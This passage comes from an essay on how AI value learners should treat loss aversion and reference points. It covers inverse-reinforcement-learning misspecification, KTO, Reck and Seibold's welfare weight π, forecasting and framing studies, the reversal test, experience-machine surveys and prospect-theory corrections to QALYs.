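Even with a normative assumption in place, the learner's model of the person will not be exact. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far a small error in that model can distort the inferred reward function. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way.

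For a wide class of models that includes Boltzmann rationality, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1. They also prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about how her actions affect the world, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance at which the learned and true reward functions are nearly unrelated.

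The discounting result depends on a way of changing rewards without changing behaviour. If we assign any number Φ to each situation, we can add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long path, these additions cancel except for a starting term, so they don't affect behaviour. But if the learner assumes γ = 0.951 when the person's true γ is 0.95, additions that are harmless in the learner's model leave a remainder of 0.001 × Φ(next situation) at every step under the true γ. If Φ is a million in some situations, the remainder is 1,000 for each step into them, which can outweigh everything the person cares about.

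A practical learner would rarely choose a reward function with terms that large, so these theorems describe what it cannot rule out more than what it will typically infer. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed reward functions as one remedy, as long as the true one is still allowed. Such a restriction may also explain why approximate models worked in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, where the learner chose from only 64 candidates in the random environments.

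In this analysis, a wrong value for β, the noise parameter, does no harm because it only rescales the reward function and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But changing β cannot correct a model that ignores loss aversion. A learner that pools buyers and sellers and values the mug at 4.50 dollars, for example, has left ownership out of its model.

A person may also still be finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who watches someone improve with experience. If the observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best for her but not how much she values the others. Someone who always picks the same action might value it at 1 and the rest at 0, or value them all equally.

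The observer can do better if the person's estimates approach her true reward function while she keeps making occasional worse choices in the proportions that the Boltzmann rule predicts. The observer can then convert the frequency of each choice into a reward, and its average error shrinks over time. The proof assumes that the person has one fixed reward function to discover.

If an observer trusts later behaviour over earlier behaviour, it will conclude from List's sportscard dealers that beginners' reluctance to trade is a mistake that experience corrects. But the dealers may instead have a different reference point. In that case, they haven't discovered what a card was worth to them all along, and their choices don't show what a mug is worth to someone who plans to keep it.

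### A baseline inside the model

Some methods build gains and losses into the learning itself. The best known in language-model training is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It needs only a judgment of whether each answer is good or bad, without comparisons between answers. Training minimises the average of

loss = λ_y − v(x, y)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The value v has the rough shape of Kahneman and Tversky's value function:

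v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the rater approved the answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if she rejected it

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and λ_y is the weight on the answer, equal to λ_D if the answer was approved and λ_U if it was rejected. The developer sets these weights and β. The term r is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under a frozen reference model. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the answers the current model would give to the prompt, which is the KL divergence between the two models.

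The calculation of z₀ does not use what the rater had, expected or was used to. Suppose she approves an answer that the model now makes twice as likely as the reference model did, so that r is about 0.69, and set β and λ_D to 1. If z₀ is 0.2, the answer counts as a gain and v is about 0.62. If the model has since drifted further from the reference model and z₀ is 1.5, the same answer counts as a loss and v is about 0.31, even though the rater, her baseline and her judgment have not changed.

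Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this reference point by assuming that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could give. A rater sees only a few of these, and she may instead compare the answer with last month's model or with what she hoped to read. The researchers explain in a footnote that they named losses like this one "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, and don't mean that a simple formula fully captures human behaviour.

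The method matched or exceeded DPO, a standard method that trains on pairwise comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But the tests measured the quality of the answers, not whether v described how raters experience gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a method that gave a reward of +1 to every preferred answer and −1 to every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on all but the largest model, which suggests that the shape of a loss can help training even when its rewards carry very little information about the rater.

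Later work has applied the same baseline in other areas. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) uses divergence from a reference model as the baseline for image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the approach to continuous control tasks. These methods may improve the systems they train, but they don't infer any person's reference point.

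### Fitting prospect theory to the user

A more direct approach is to model the person who gives the feedback. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a preliminary study, does this for a robot that moves among pedestrians. It uses cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory in which people also distort probabilities. In one of the study's settings, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 8 per cent. A learner that assumes people weigh probabilities correctly can explain the resulting choices only by changing the reward function, for example by overestimating how bad collisions are to the user.

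The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each one, Tung and colleagues simulated 50 possible outcomes and described them by five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to move aside, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. The simulated users compared actions using fixed weights on these features. Some followed expected utility, some had Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, and some had a λ of 3 and distorted probabilities more strongly.

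Tung and colleagues tested two learners on new scenes. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the feature weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. They measured each learner's regret against the action the simulated user would choose. With expected-utility users, the simpler learner had lower regret because the extra parameters only made learning less efficient. With prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. The study plots these results as averages over five runs and doesn't include a table of regret values.

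The result is encouraging, but the successful learner used the same type of model that generated the choices. Real users may not follow prospect theory as closely as the simulated ones, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The formula includes a reference point, r, but the study's list of user parameters gives no value for it, and the simulated users have no history of expectations that could shift it.

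If the method worked perfectly with real people, the robot would know a user's weights on time, safety and comfort, and separately her loss-aversion coefficient, λ, which we can suppose is 2.25. Suppose also that a shortcut is equally likely to save her three minutes or cost her two. It saves half a minute on average, so her weights alone favor it. With loss aversion included, its score is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −0.75, so the robot can correctly predict that she would refuse it. The designer still has to decide whether the robot should take the shortcut for her.

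## Whether aversion to loss is an error or part of what a person values

Whether the robot should take the shortcut depends on why its user would refuse. If her aversion to losing two minutes is an error, the robot does her a favour by overruling it. If she values not losing time she had counted on, the robot wrongs her. Economists face the same question when they judge policies, and Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, turn it into a single number, π:

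welfare = intrinsic utility + π × gain-loss utility

π is the weight that reference dependence gets in welfare. It is 0 if reference dependence is an error, so that only intrinsic utility counts, and 1 if it is a genuine preference, so that welfare is the same as decision utility. The person behaves the same way in both cases, so choosing a value for π requires a normative assumption.

### A worked example

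Suppose a person buys x units of a good at a price of 6 each. She gets intrinsic utility of 10x − x²/2 from them, measured in money, or 4x − x²/2 after subtracting what she paid. Her reference point is 6 units. Each unit below that lowers her gain-loss utility by 3, and units above it add none.

Below 6 units, one more unit is worth about 4 − x after subtracting its price, and it also spares her a loss of 3. The total, 7 − x, is positive, so she keeps buying. Above 6 units, one more unit is worth only 4 − x, which is negative, so she stops at 6.

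| Reference point | Units | Intrinsic utility after paying | Gain-loss utility | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

An assistant that shops for her should buy 4 units if her loss aversion is an error (π = 0) and 6 if it is a preference (π = 1). Reck and Seibold allow only these two values of π, but the formula also works for values in between. The best amount is 4 + 3π, up to a maximum of 6, so someone who thinks her loss aversion is half error (π = 0.5) would buy 5.5.

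In the last row, her reference point has fallen to 4. She now buys 4 units of her own accord and her welfare is 8 on either view, so nobody has to decide what π is. (An AI system could bring this about by lowering what she expects, which raises problems of its own.)

### When π makes no difference

Reck and Seibold prove that this agreement holds generally under certain conditions. A change in the reference point affects welfare in two ways. The direct effect is the change in gain-loss utility if the person keeps buying the same amount, and it counts only if π is 1. The behavioural effect comes from the change in what she buys. It counts only if π is 0, because if π is 1 she is already choosing what is best for her and gains almost nothing from a small adjustment. They show that the two effects never point in opposite directions. If reference dependence makes her buy more than she otherwise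 would, lowering the reference point cannot hurt her on either view.

The proof assumes that outcomes are certain and that gain-loss utility is zero at the reference point, steeper just below it than just above it, and linear on each side. The linearity assumption excludes the flattening in Tversky and Kahneman's value function, which can reverse the result far from the reference point. Reck and Seibold reply that there is little evidence of flattening when outcomes are certain.

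The size of the effect can still depend on π. With a reference point of 8, the woman in the example would buy 7 units. Lowering the reference point to 7.5 would halve her shortfall without changing how much she buys. She would gain 1.5 from this if π is 1 and nothing if π is 0.

The direction also depends on whether she overweights losses or underweights gains, and neither her choices nor the mug trades can show which. Suppose her intrinsic utility is 13x − x²/2 and she undervalues each unit above her reference point by 3. She would make the same purchases, but lowering her reference point from 6 to 4 would now reduce her welfare from 24 to 20, whatever the value of π. Reck and Seibold call this gain discounting and set it aside because psychological and neurological evidence favours loss aversion. Their proposition therefore removes one normative assumption but still needs evidence about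 why people weight losses more than gains.

Changes in price are different, because whether they raise welfare can depend on π. Suppose the reference point stays at 6 and a public agency pays the woman 3 for each unit by which her purchases fall short of 6. The payment cancels her loss aversion, and she buys 4. Because the payment is a transfer, it adds nothing to total welfare. The change in her purchases raises total welfare from 6 to 8 if π is 0, but lowers it from 6 to 2 if π is 1.

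### When Germans retire

Reck and Seibold apply the framework to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. Official letters describe this as the normal time to retire, and about thirty times as many people retired in the month they reached it as would be expected if retirement ages were distributed smoothly. Financial incentives cannot explain the spike, because the pension rules gave workers an extra reward for continuing past 65. The researchers infer that workers treat the normal age as a reference point and see later retirement as a loss of leisure. They estimate that this sense of loss makes each month of work past the normal age worse by the equivalent of 46 per cent of a month's gross wage.

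They then simulate two reforms that both delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. One raises the normal age to 66, which lowers the reference point for leisure. The other raises the pension bonus for working past the normal age from 6 to 10.44 per cent a year, which makes leisure more expensive. The table gives the effects in euros per worker.

| | Normal age raised to 66 | Larger bonus for later retirement |
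|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Worker's own welfare if π = 0 | +1,280 | +9,960 |
| Worker's own welfare if π = 1 | +2,391 | +1,217 |
| Total if π = 0 | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Total if π = 1 | +8,749 | −523 |

Raising the normal retirement age helps on either view. The larger bonus helps if workers retire too early by mistake, but does slight harm overall if they are right to mind working past 65. The best size for the bonus is 20.4 per cent a year if π is 0 and 7.8 per cent if π is 1.

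In slides from June 2025, Reck and Seibold connect these results to a cautious rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel that counts one option as better than another only if it is better for both values of π. The higher retirement age passes this test, but the larger bonus does not.

However, most of the gain from a higher retirement age goes to the public finances. In practice, such reforms usually cut the pensions of people who retire before the new age. With that cut included, the total gain stays the same, but the average worker loses 2,379 euros if π is 0 and 1,268 euros if π is 1.

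The agreement also weakens when workers have a second reference point. Some may work until 65 because having less to spend than a normal retiree would feel like a loss. Raising the normal retirement age raises that reference point and lowers the one for leisure. Reck and Seibold's preferred estimate is that 13 per cent of the people in the spike would otherwise have retired earlier. The total gain is then 7,630 euros if π is 0 and 2,713 euros if π is 1. Their *Supplemental Appendix for "The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence"* shows that workers themselves lose on both views in this case, even without a pension cut.

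If the share were between about 18 and 40 per cent, the reform would be good if π = 0 and bad if π = 1. This doesn't contradict the proposition, which concerns one person at a time. A reform that applies to everyone helps some people and harms others, and π affects how much each group's gains and losses count. In the published version of the paper, Reck and Seibold (2026) claim a benefit only from "local increases" in the retirement age. Without a second reference point, the model would imply that the age should be raised indefinitely, although few workers would believe that 80 is a normal age to retire.

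### Do losses hurt less than people expect?

One argument for setting π to 0 is that loss aversion is based on a false prediction. People avoid losses because they expect a loss to hurt more than an equal gain would please them, but losses hurt less than they expect. A choice based on a false prediction is poor evidence of what someone values, so a learner should discount it.

The main evidence comes from two experiments in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006). In the second, 51 students received 5 dollars and then faced a coin toss that would win them 5 more or cost them 3. They expected losing 3 dollars to change their mood more than winning 5. The losers were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while the winners' predictions were about right. Of 21 people in a separate group, 16 had said they would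 refuse this bet.

In the other experiment, people won or lost 4 dollars in a card-guessing game. Those who only watched and predicted their feelings expected the loss to matter more than the gain. Among the 25 who played, the winners were no happier than the losers. That comparison is too small to show that people feel gains and losses equally strongly, and the stakes were a few dollars that the experimenters had just handed out.

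The students' thoughts help to explain the result. Before the toss, they expected to dwell on their disappointment if they lost. Afterwards, most losers thought about the 2 dollars they still had. In effect, they had changed their reference point from the 5 dollars they held before the toss to the zero dollars they had arrived with. Kermer and colleagues argue that people fail to foresee how readily they will make this change.

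The general finding that people overestimate their feelings has broad support. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, concludes that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but overestimate how strongly they will react. This alone doesn't explain loss aversion, because people who exaggerated gains and losses equally would still weigh them correctly against each other. The argument holds only if people exaggerate losses more than gains, which is what Kermer and colleagues found.

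Later evidence is divided. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report in a review that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices were. Reck and Seibold draw the opposite conclusion, that the pain of losing is real, and cite the same review among other work. They point to activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, and to experiments in which people who regulated their emotions became less loss-averse. Both claims could be true, since a loss may cause a brief, strong reaction that no longer affects a person's mood by the time a researcher asks about it.

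The argument also assumes that people's predictions about their feelings cause their choices. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues tested this in *Models of Affective Decision Making* (2016) by asking people how various wins and losses felt and using the answers to predict their gambles. The feelings were about as strong for losses as for gains, but people were loss-averse because they gave their feelings about losses more weight when they chose. If that is right, correcting someone's predictions about her feelings would not remove her loss aversion, and we would still have to ask whether the extra weight was a mistake.

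### Choices that change with the wording

A second argument for error comes from framing effects. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. In this version 72 per cent chose the certain option, but only 22 per cent chose it when it was described as 400 deaths. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and again found a clear effect, about half as large as the original.

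One objection is that the two descriptions mean different things to readers. Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found no framing effect when the problem said "exactly 200". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found one after removing the ambiguity (*Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, 2016). The ambiguity probably accounts for some of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

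O'Donoghue and Sprenger think it is natural to count gain-loss utility if it reflects real pleasure and pain, but they add that small changes in experimental procedure can make people reclassify gains as losses, which casts doubt on counting it. The doubt is most serious when the reference point exists only in the description. In the disease problem, "200 saved" and "400 deaths" describe the same outcome, so nothing lasting corresponds to the change in choice, and it's hard to see why a learner should preserve it. By contrast, a woman who sells her mug no longer has it, however the sale is described. Framing experiments therefore give a strong reason to set π at or near 0 for some choices, and a weaker reason to do so for all of them.

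### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. They would ask someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she says yes, she believes that its present level is at least a local optimum. She owes an explanation of why it happens to be at such a good level, and without one we have reason to suspect bias.

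The woman in the worked example would fail this test. When her reference point is 6 units, she thinks 5 and 7 are both worse, and if it were 5, she would think 4 and 6 were both worse. She is content to stay at any reference point between 4 and 7, so we can learn very little from her satisfaction about which level is best.

Hartman, Doane and Woo found a similar pattern among Californian electricity customers in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (1991). Customers with reliable service and customers with frequent power cuts chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they had, and 6 per cent preferred the other group's service at a 30 per cent discount. Of those with frequent cuts, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and 6 per cent preferred the reliable service at a 30 per cent higher price. Some households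 may have adjusted sensibly to their own service, for instance by buying lamps, but it is very unlikely that both groups just happened to have the combination that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord accept several explanations that would pass the test. A change may be risky or costly to make, or evolution may have already brought the quantity close to its best level. Their second version, the double reversal test, is meant to address some of these. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and people agree to a treatment that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical disappears, so the treatment will now leave people more intelligent than before. Anyone who would not reverse the treatment then has reason to favour it even if there had never been a chemical.

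Someone who thinks that π is 1 can answer the first test by saying that losses are a harm that comes with change. If giving up a unit really does make the woman worse off by 3, that explains why she wants to stay where she is. But the harm from a change is usually temporary, while the benefit may last for years. To justify refusing a lasting improvement, she would have to expect the loss to go on hurting, and research on adaptation gives her reason to doubt that for many kinds of change. The reversal test therefore doesn't settle the value of π, but it shifts attention to how much a loss hurts and for how long.

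### Evidence that losses are felt more

Real losses of income do seem to hurt more than equal gains please. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (2013), Boyce, Wood and colleagues used data on 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain. They found that a fall in income lowered well-being by more than an equal rise improved it, and that the diminishing value of extra money did not explain the difference. They presented this as a challenge to the claim that loss aversion is only a forecasting error.

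De Neve, Ward and colleagues found the same pattern for whole economies in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (2018). They used surveys from more than 150 countries, including answers from 2.3 million Americans and four decades of European data. Reported well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth.

These samples are far larger than those in the coin-toss studies, and the losses are real. But people often lose income because they have become ill, lost a job or separated from a partner, and researchers can adjust only for the events they have measured. A recession also frightens people whose own income hasn't changed. The ratio of more than two between bad and good years is close to many laboratory estimates of λ, but it measures something different.

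Whether people report feeling losses more intensely than gains also depends on how researchers ask. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues argue in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010) that people normally judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains, so a "5" need not mean the same for both. People rated losses as more intense when the questions encouraged them to compare losses with gains directly, but not when the questions discouraged this. Judging losses and gains separately could partly explain Kermer and colleagues' null result, although they thought it implausible that people would use the scale differently for losses but not for gains.

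If people do feel losses more strongly than equal gains, that justifies loss aversion only to the extent of the difference in feeling. Suppose a person's choices give a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain, but she feels losses only 1.5 times as strongly. Her choices then give losses an extra weight of 1.25, of which her feelings justify 0.5, or 40 per cent. With π at 0.4, the best purchase in the worked example would be 5.2 units. The felt ratio of 1.5 is invented, and no study has established one that a designer could use for every kind of loss.

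### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. A college might for this reason refuse to replace a fine old library with a slightly finer new one. A large enough improvement can outweigh this reason. But Cohen's defense of preferring the status quo doesn't depend on how anyone will feel, so it doesn't rest on a mistake about feelings.

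In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that if rationality depends only on a person's own attitudes, there is no plausible ground for calling all status quo bias irrational. If some preferences are irrational whatever the person's attitudes, a special regard for existing things of value may still be rational. Such regard would also answer the reversal test, because it explains why changes in either direction can be bad.

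This argument covers only part of loss aversion. Selling a mug doesn't destroy it, and the mug is as valuable in the buyer's kitchen as in the seller's. To justify her higher selling price, the seller would need a reason to value her own connection with the mug. Cohen allows for valuing a thing because of what it means to a particular person, but this fits a mug she has used for ten years much better than one she received a few minutes ago. Few people cherish particular dollars, so the argument doesn't support refusing a favourable coin toss. German workers who dislike retiring after 65 are not protecting an existing thing, since the extra year of leisure hasn't happened yet.

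An assistant that accepted Cohen's view would therefore need to know what a person would be losing. It would hesitate to replace a family home with a better one, but it could treat two equally good savings accounts as interchangeable.

### The experience machine, in both directions

The forecasting studies and the income studies both judge loss aversion by how people feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick questioned whether feelings are all that matters. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank and believed they were real. Nozick thought we would refuse to connect to it for life, because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

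In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reports that 84 per cent of students given a version of Nozick's thought experiment chose reality over a machine that would give them better experiences. If people cared only about experience, nearly all of them should have chosen the machine. But reality was also the students' status quo, so they may have been protecting the life they had.

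Felipe De Brigard reversed the starting point in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to such a machine by mistake and that their life so far had been a simulation. They could stay connected or return to reality. He gave three groups of roughly two dozen students each different information about their real lives.

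| Real life outside the machine | Stay connected | Return to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No details given | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly everyone should have left in all three cases. About half stayed even when leaving meant a rich and glamorous life. This suggests that some of the resistance to Nozick's machine comes from attachment to a familiar life, real or not. It also counts against the view that people care only about the quality of their experience, unless the students who stayed thought life in Monaco would be less pleasant than their own.

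The middle row is the best evidence that reality matters to people. These students had no promise of a better life outside, yet 54 per cent were willing to give up the life they knew. Those who chose to stay may have been as much cautious about an unknown life as loyal to the status quo.

The 30-point difference between 84 and 54 per cent does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two studies used different students, and Nozick's machine offers better experiences while De Brigard's offers the ones people already have. Weijers tried to remove the baseline by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his time in a machine without knowing it, and 55 per cent thought the machine was the better choice. The stranger's position is much like that of the choosers in the mug experiments, who owned nothing when they decided. The result may also reflect people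 giving comfort more weight when they choose for someone else.

Cohen's conservatism supports refusing to enter the machine, because a person who plugs in abandons real friends and real work. It gives much less support to staying in, since the friends inside were never real. The students who stayed may value the continuity of their own lives, or they may simply be reluctant to lose what they are used to, and their answers would be the same in either case.

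## Proposals that correct for the baseline

A health service faces a version of the value learner's problem when it decides which treatments to pay for, because the people it consults give answers that shift with the baseline. Economists and health researchers have proposed several corrections, based on different views of where people go wrong. Some would measure feelings instead of relying on choices. Others would keep the choices but subtract an estimate of the bias, or tell people what they seem to have overlooked and ask again.

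### Measuring feelings instead of choices

Kahneman has proposed that governments judge policies by experienced utility, because people mispredict how outcomes will feel. They underestimate how far they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about when they decide, an error called the focusing illusion. A woman comparing houses thinks about the garden, but once she lives there she thinks about other things for most of the day. A learner that measured her feelings directly would avoid both errors.

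A measure of feelings could also compare lives when preferences change. Loewenstein and Ubel give the example of addiction. An addict may want the drug more than anything else, but the measure can still rank his life below that of someone who never started.

Collecting the measurements is harder. Passing moods can affect people's answers to general questions about their lives, and beeping people throughout the day is expensive and disturbs them. In 2004, Kahneman and four colleagues published a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and write down when each began and ended. For each episode, they record where they were, what they were doing and with whom, and rate a list of feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The researcher then subtracts the average rating of the unpleasant feelings from that of the pleasant ones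 and weights the result by the length of the episode.

For the woman who bought the house, an invented working day might look like this:

| Episode | Hours | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Net | Net × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to work | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Office | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| Drive home | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Evening at home | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |

The total is 34 over 15 hours, or about 2.3 an hour. If the four episodes counted equally, the average would be only 1. Because the durations come from the clock, she cannot neglect them as the students did when they rated film clips. But she still rates each episode from memory, so her rating may reflect how it felt at its peak or its end.

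Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger later suggested a simpler score, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. If her strongest feeling was unpleasant during both drives and at no other time, her score is 2 hours out of 15, or 13 per cent. The score depends only on which feeling is strongest in each episode, so differences in how people use the scale matter less. But mild irritation and despair count the same.

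The main objection to all these measures is that a condition people adapt to, as the colostomy patients did, would count for almost nothing. Defenders of experienced utility can reply that better measures would find the missing harm. Loewenstein and Ubel describe people who have lost someone young. Years later their average mood has recovered, but grief still returns in short bursts. A schedule with one beep in every 90 minutes would catch a ten-minute burst only one time in nine. Yet catching every burst would hardly change the result, because the measure weights grief by how long it lasts. If grief puts someone ten points below her usual mood for ten minutes a week, her average over 112 waking hours falls by about 0.015 points.

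Researchers could instead widen what counts as experience, for instance by also measuring how much meaning people find in what they do. A learner with a mood score and a meaning score then has to know how to weigh one against the other. If it infers the weights from people's choices, it brings back the errors it was supposed to avoid. Otherwise the designer has to choose them. A wider measure would still omit things that people value without experiencing them, such as abilities they never use. Loewenstein and Ubel also mention people who spend years caring for a sick relative and are miserable throughout. These people might feel even worse if they stopped, but Loewenstein and Ubel doubt this, though they know of no evidence against it.

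### Subtracting the bias from a choice

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in a worse state counts as a fraction. One way to find the fraction is the standard gamble. A person imagines choosing between living with an illness for a fixed number of years and taking a treatment that will either restore her to full health for those years or kill her at once. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the person finds the two options equally good.

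*The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) gives the example of someone with moderate back pain who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk. The usual calculation values a year with back pain at 0.9, because a 90 per cent chance of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of 0 average out to 0.9. That calculation assumes that she follows expected utility theory, weighting each outcome by its probability and giving losses no extra weight.

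Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting such answers with prospect theory. Take life with back pain as the reference point and call its value U. The treatment then offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U with probability 1 − p. When the two options seem equally good to her, the weighted gain and loss must balance:

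w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Here λ is the loss-aversion coefficient, and w⁺ and w⁻ turn the probabilities of gains and losses into the weights people give them. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used the function w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ) and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these estimates, a 90 per cent chance of a cure has a weight of about 0.71, and a 10 per cent chance of death has a weight of about 0.17. With λ at 2.25, U is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or 0.65.

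Her back pain is worse by the corrected estimate than her answer suggested. If she overweights the risk of death and still accepts a 10 per cent chance of it, her pain must be quite bad. The table shows the results of the same formula for other answers.

| Highest risk of death accepted | Uncorrected value | Loss aversion removed | Probability distortion removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
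| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Curing the back pain for ten years is worth 1 QALY before the correction and 3.5 after, so the correction could easily determine whether a health service pays for the treatment.

The evidence for the correction is that it makes inconsistent answers agree. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared gambles in which people adjust the probability, as above, with gambles in which they name a guaranteed outcome that is as good as a fixed gamble. Under expected utility theory, both should give the same values. The values differed, and the correction removed the discrepancy. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off for three health states, and their differences disappeared after correction.

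For one of these states, the standard gamble gave a value of 0.71 and the time trade-off gave 0.61. Correction lowered these to about 0.44 and 0.46. *The Corrective Approach*, by Lipman and colleagues, works out what this would mean for a treatment that costs 20,000 euros a year and restores patients to full health for 30 years. Before correction, the treatment would cost about 68,000 euros per QALY by the standard gamble and 51,000 by the time trade-off. After correction, it would cost about 36,000 and 37,000 respectively.

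Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence for a correction than it seems. Lipman and colleagues warn that corrections may push values towards the middle of the scale, where any two methods will agree more closely. Correction also leaves full health at 1 while lowering every other state, which opens a gap between perfect health and even slight illness. In the table, a condition that someone would risk only a 1 per cent chance of death to cure moves from 0.01 to 0.09 below full health. Nobody has shown that people regard slight illness as that much worse than perfect health.

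The correction also depends on knowing the baseline. Lipman and colleagues cite evidence that people usually take the illness in the question as their reference point. But suppose the woman with back pain still measures from full health. Living with the pain is then a certain loss of 1 − U, and the treatment carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. Both options involve only losses, so λ cancels out and U is 1 − 0.17, or 0.83. Her answer therefore gives 0.65 or 0.83 depending on the baseline, and choosing the wrong one introduces an error as large as many of those the method is supposed to remove.

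People also differ in how loss-averse they are. If the woman has no loss aversion, her corrected value is 0.81, and applying the average λ to her would make her seem much worse off than she is. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, therefore measured loss aversion and the discounting of future years separately for each of 150 members of the public. This removes the need for an average but adds questions to every interview.

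Even perfect measurement would not show that a person's departure from expected utility theory is a mistake. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume it is, which amounts to setting π to 0 in Reck and Seibold's formula.

In *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman and colleagues give the more limited justification that the standard gamble is supposed to measure how bad an illness is, so a person's attitude to risk should not affect the result. They accept that loss aversion may be a real preference, and suggest that policymakers could later add a premium for preventing losses. Health economists already propose something similar for time, removing each person's discounting from her answers before applying a rate for society as a whole. Correcting for loss aversion makes sense when valuing treatments nationally, although in 2019 no country's guidelines had adopted the correction. It helps less with a single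 patient, because whoever acts for her still has to decide whether her fear of dying counts.

### Informing people and asking again

If people make large sacrifices to avoid disability because they don't know they would adapt, telling them should reduce the sacrifices. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an exercise that Ubel and colleagues designed for this in 2005. Participants thought of good and bad events from their past and considered whether their feelings had grown stronger or weaker with time, and whether the lasting effect was larger or smaller than they would have predicted. Afterwards they rated the quality of life with paraplegia or a below-knee amputation higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

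Damschroder and others then tested whether the exercise also changed what people would give up. Participants considered paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation below the knee or chronic pain. Some answered a standard gamble and others a time trade-off, and a random half of each group did the exercise first. The exercise had no significant effect on either measure for any of the four conditions. People who had come to see that they would be fairly happy with a disability were still willing to risk death or give up years of life to avoid it.

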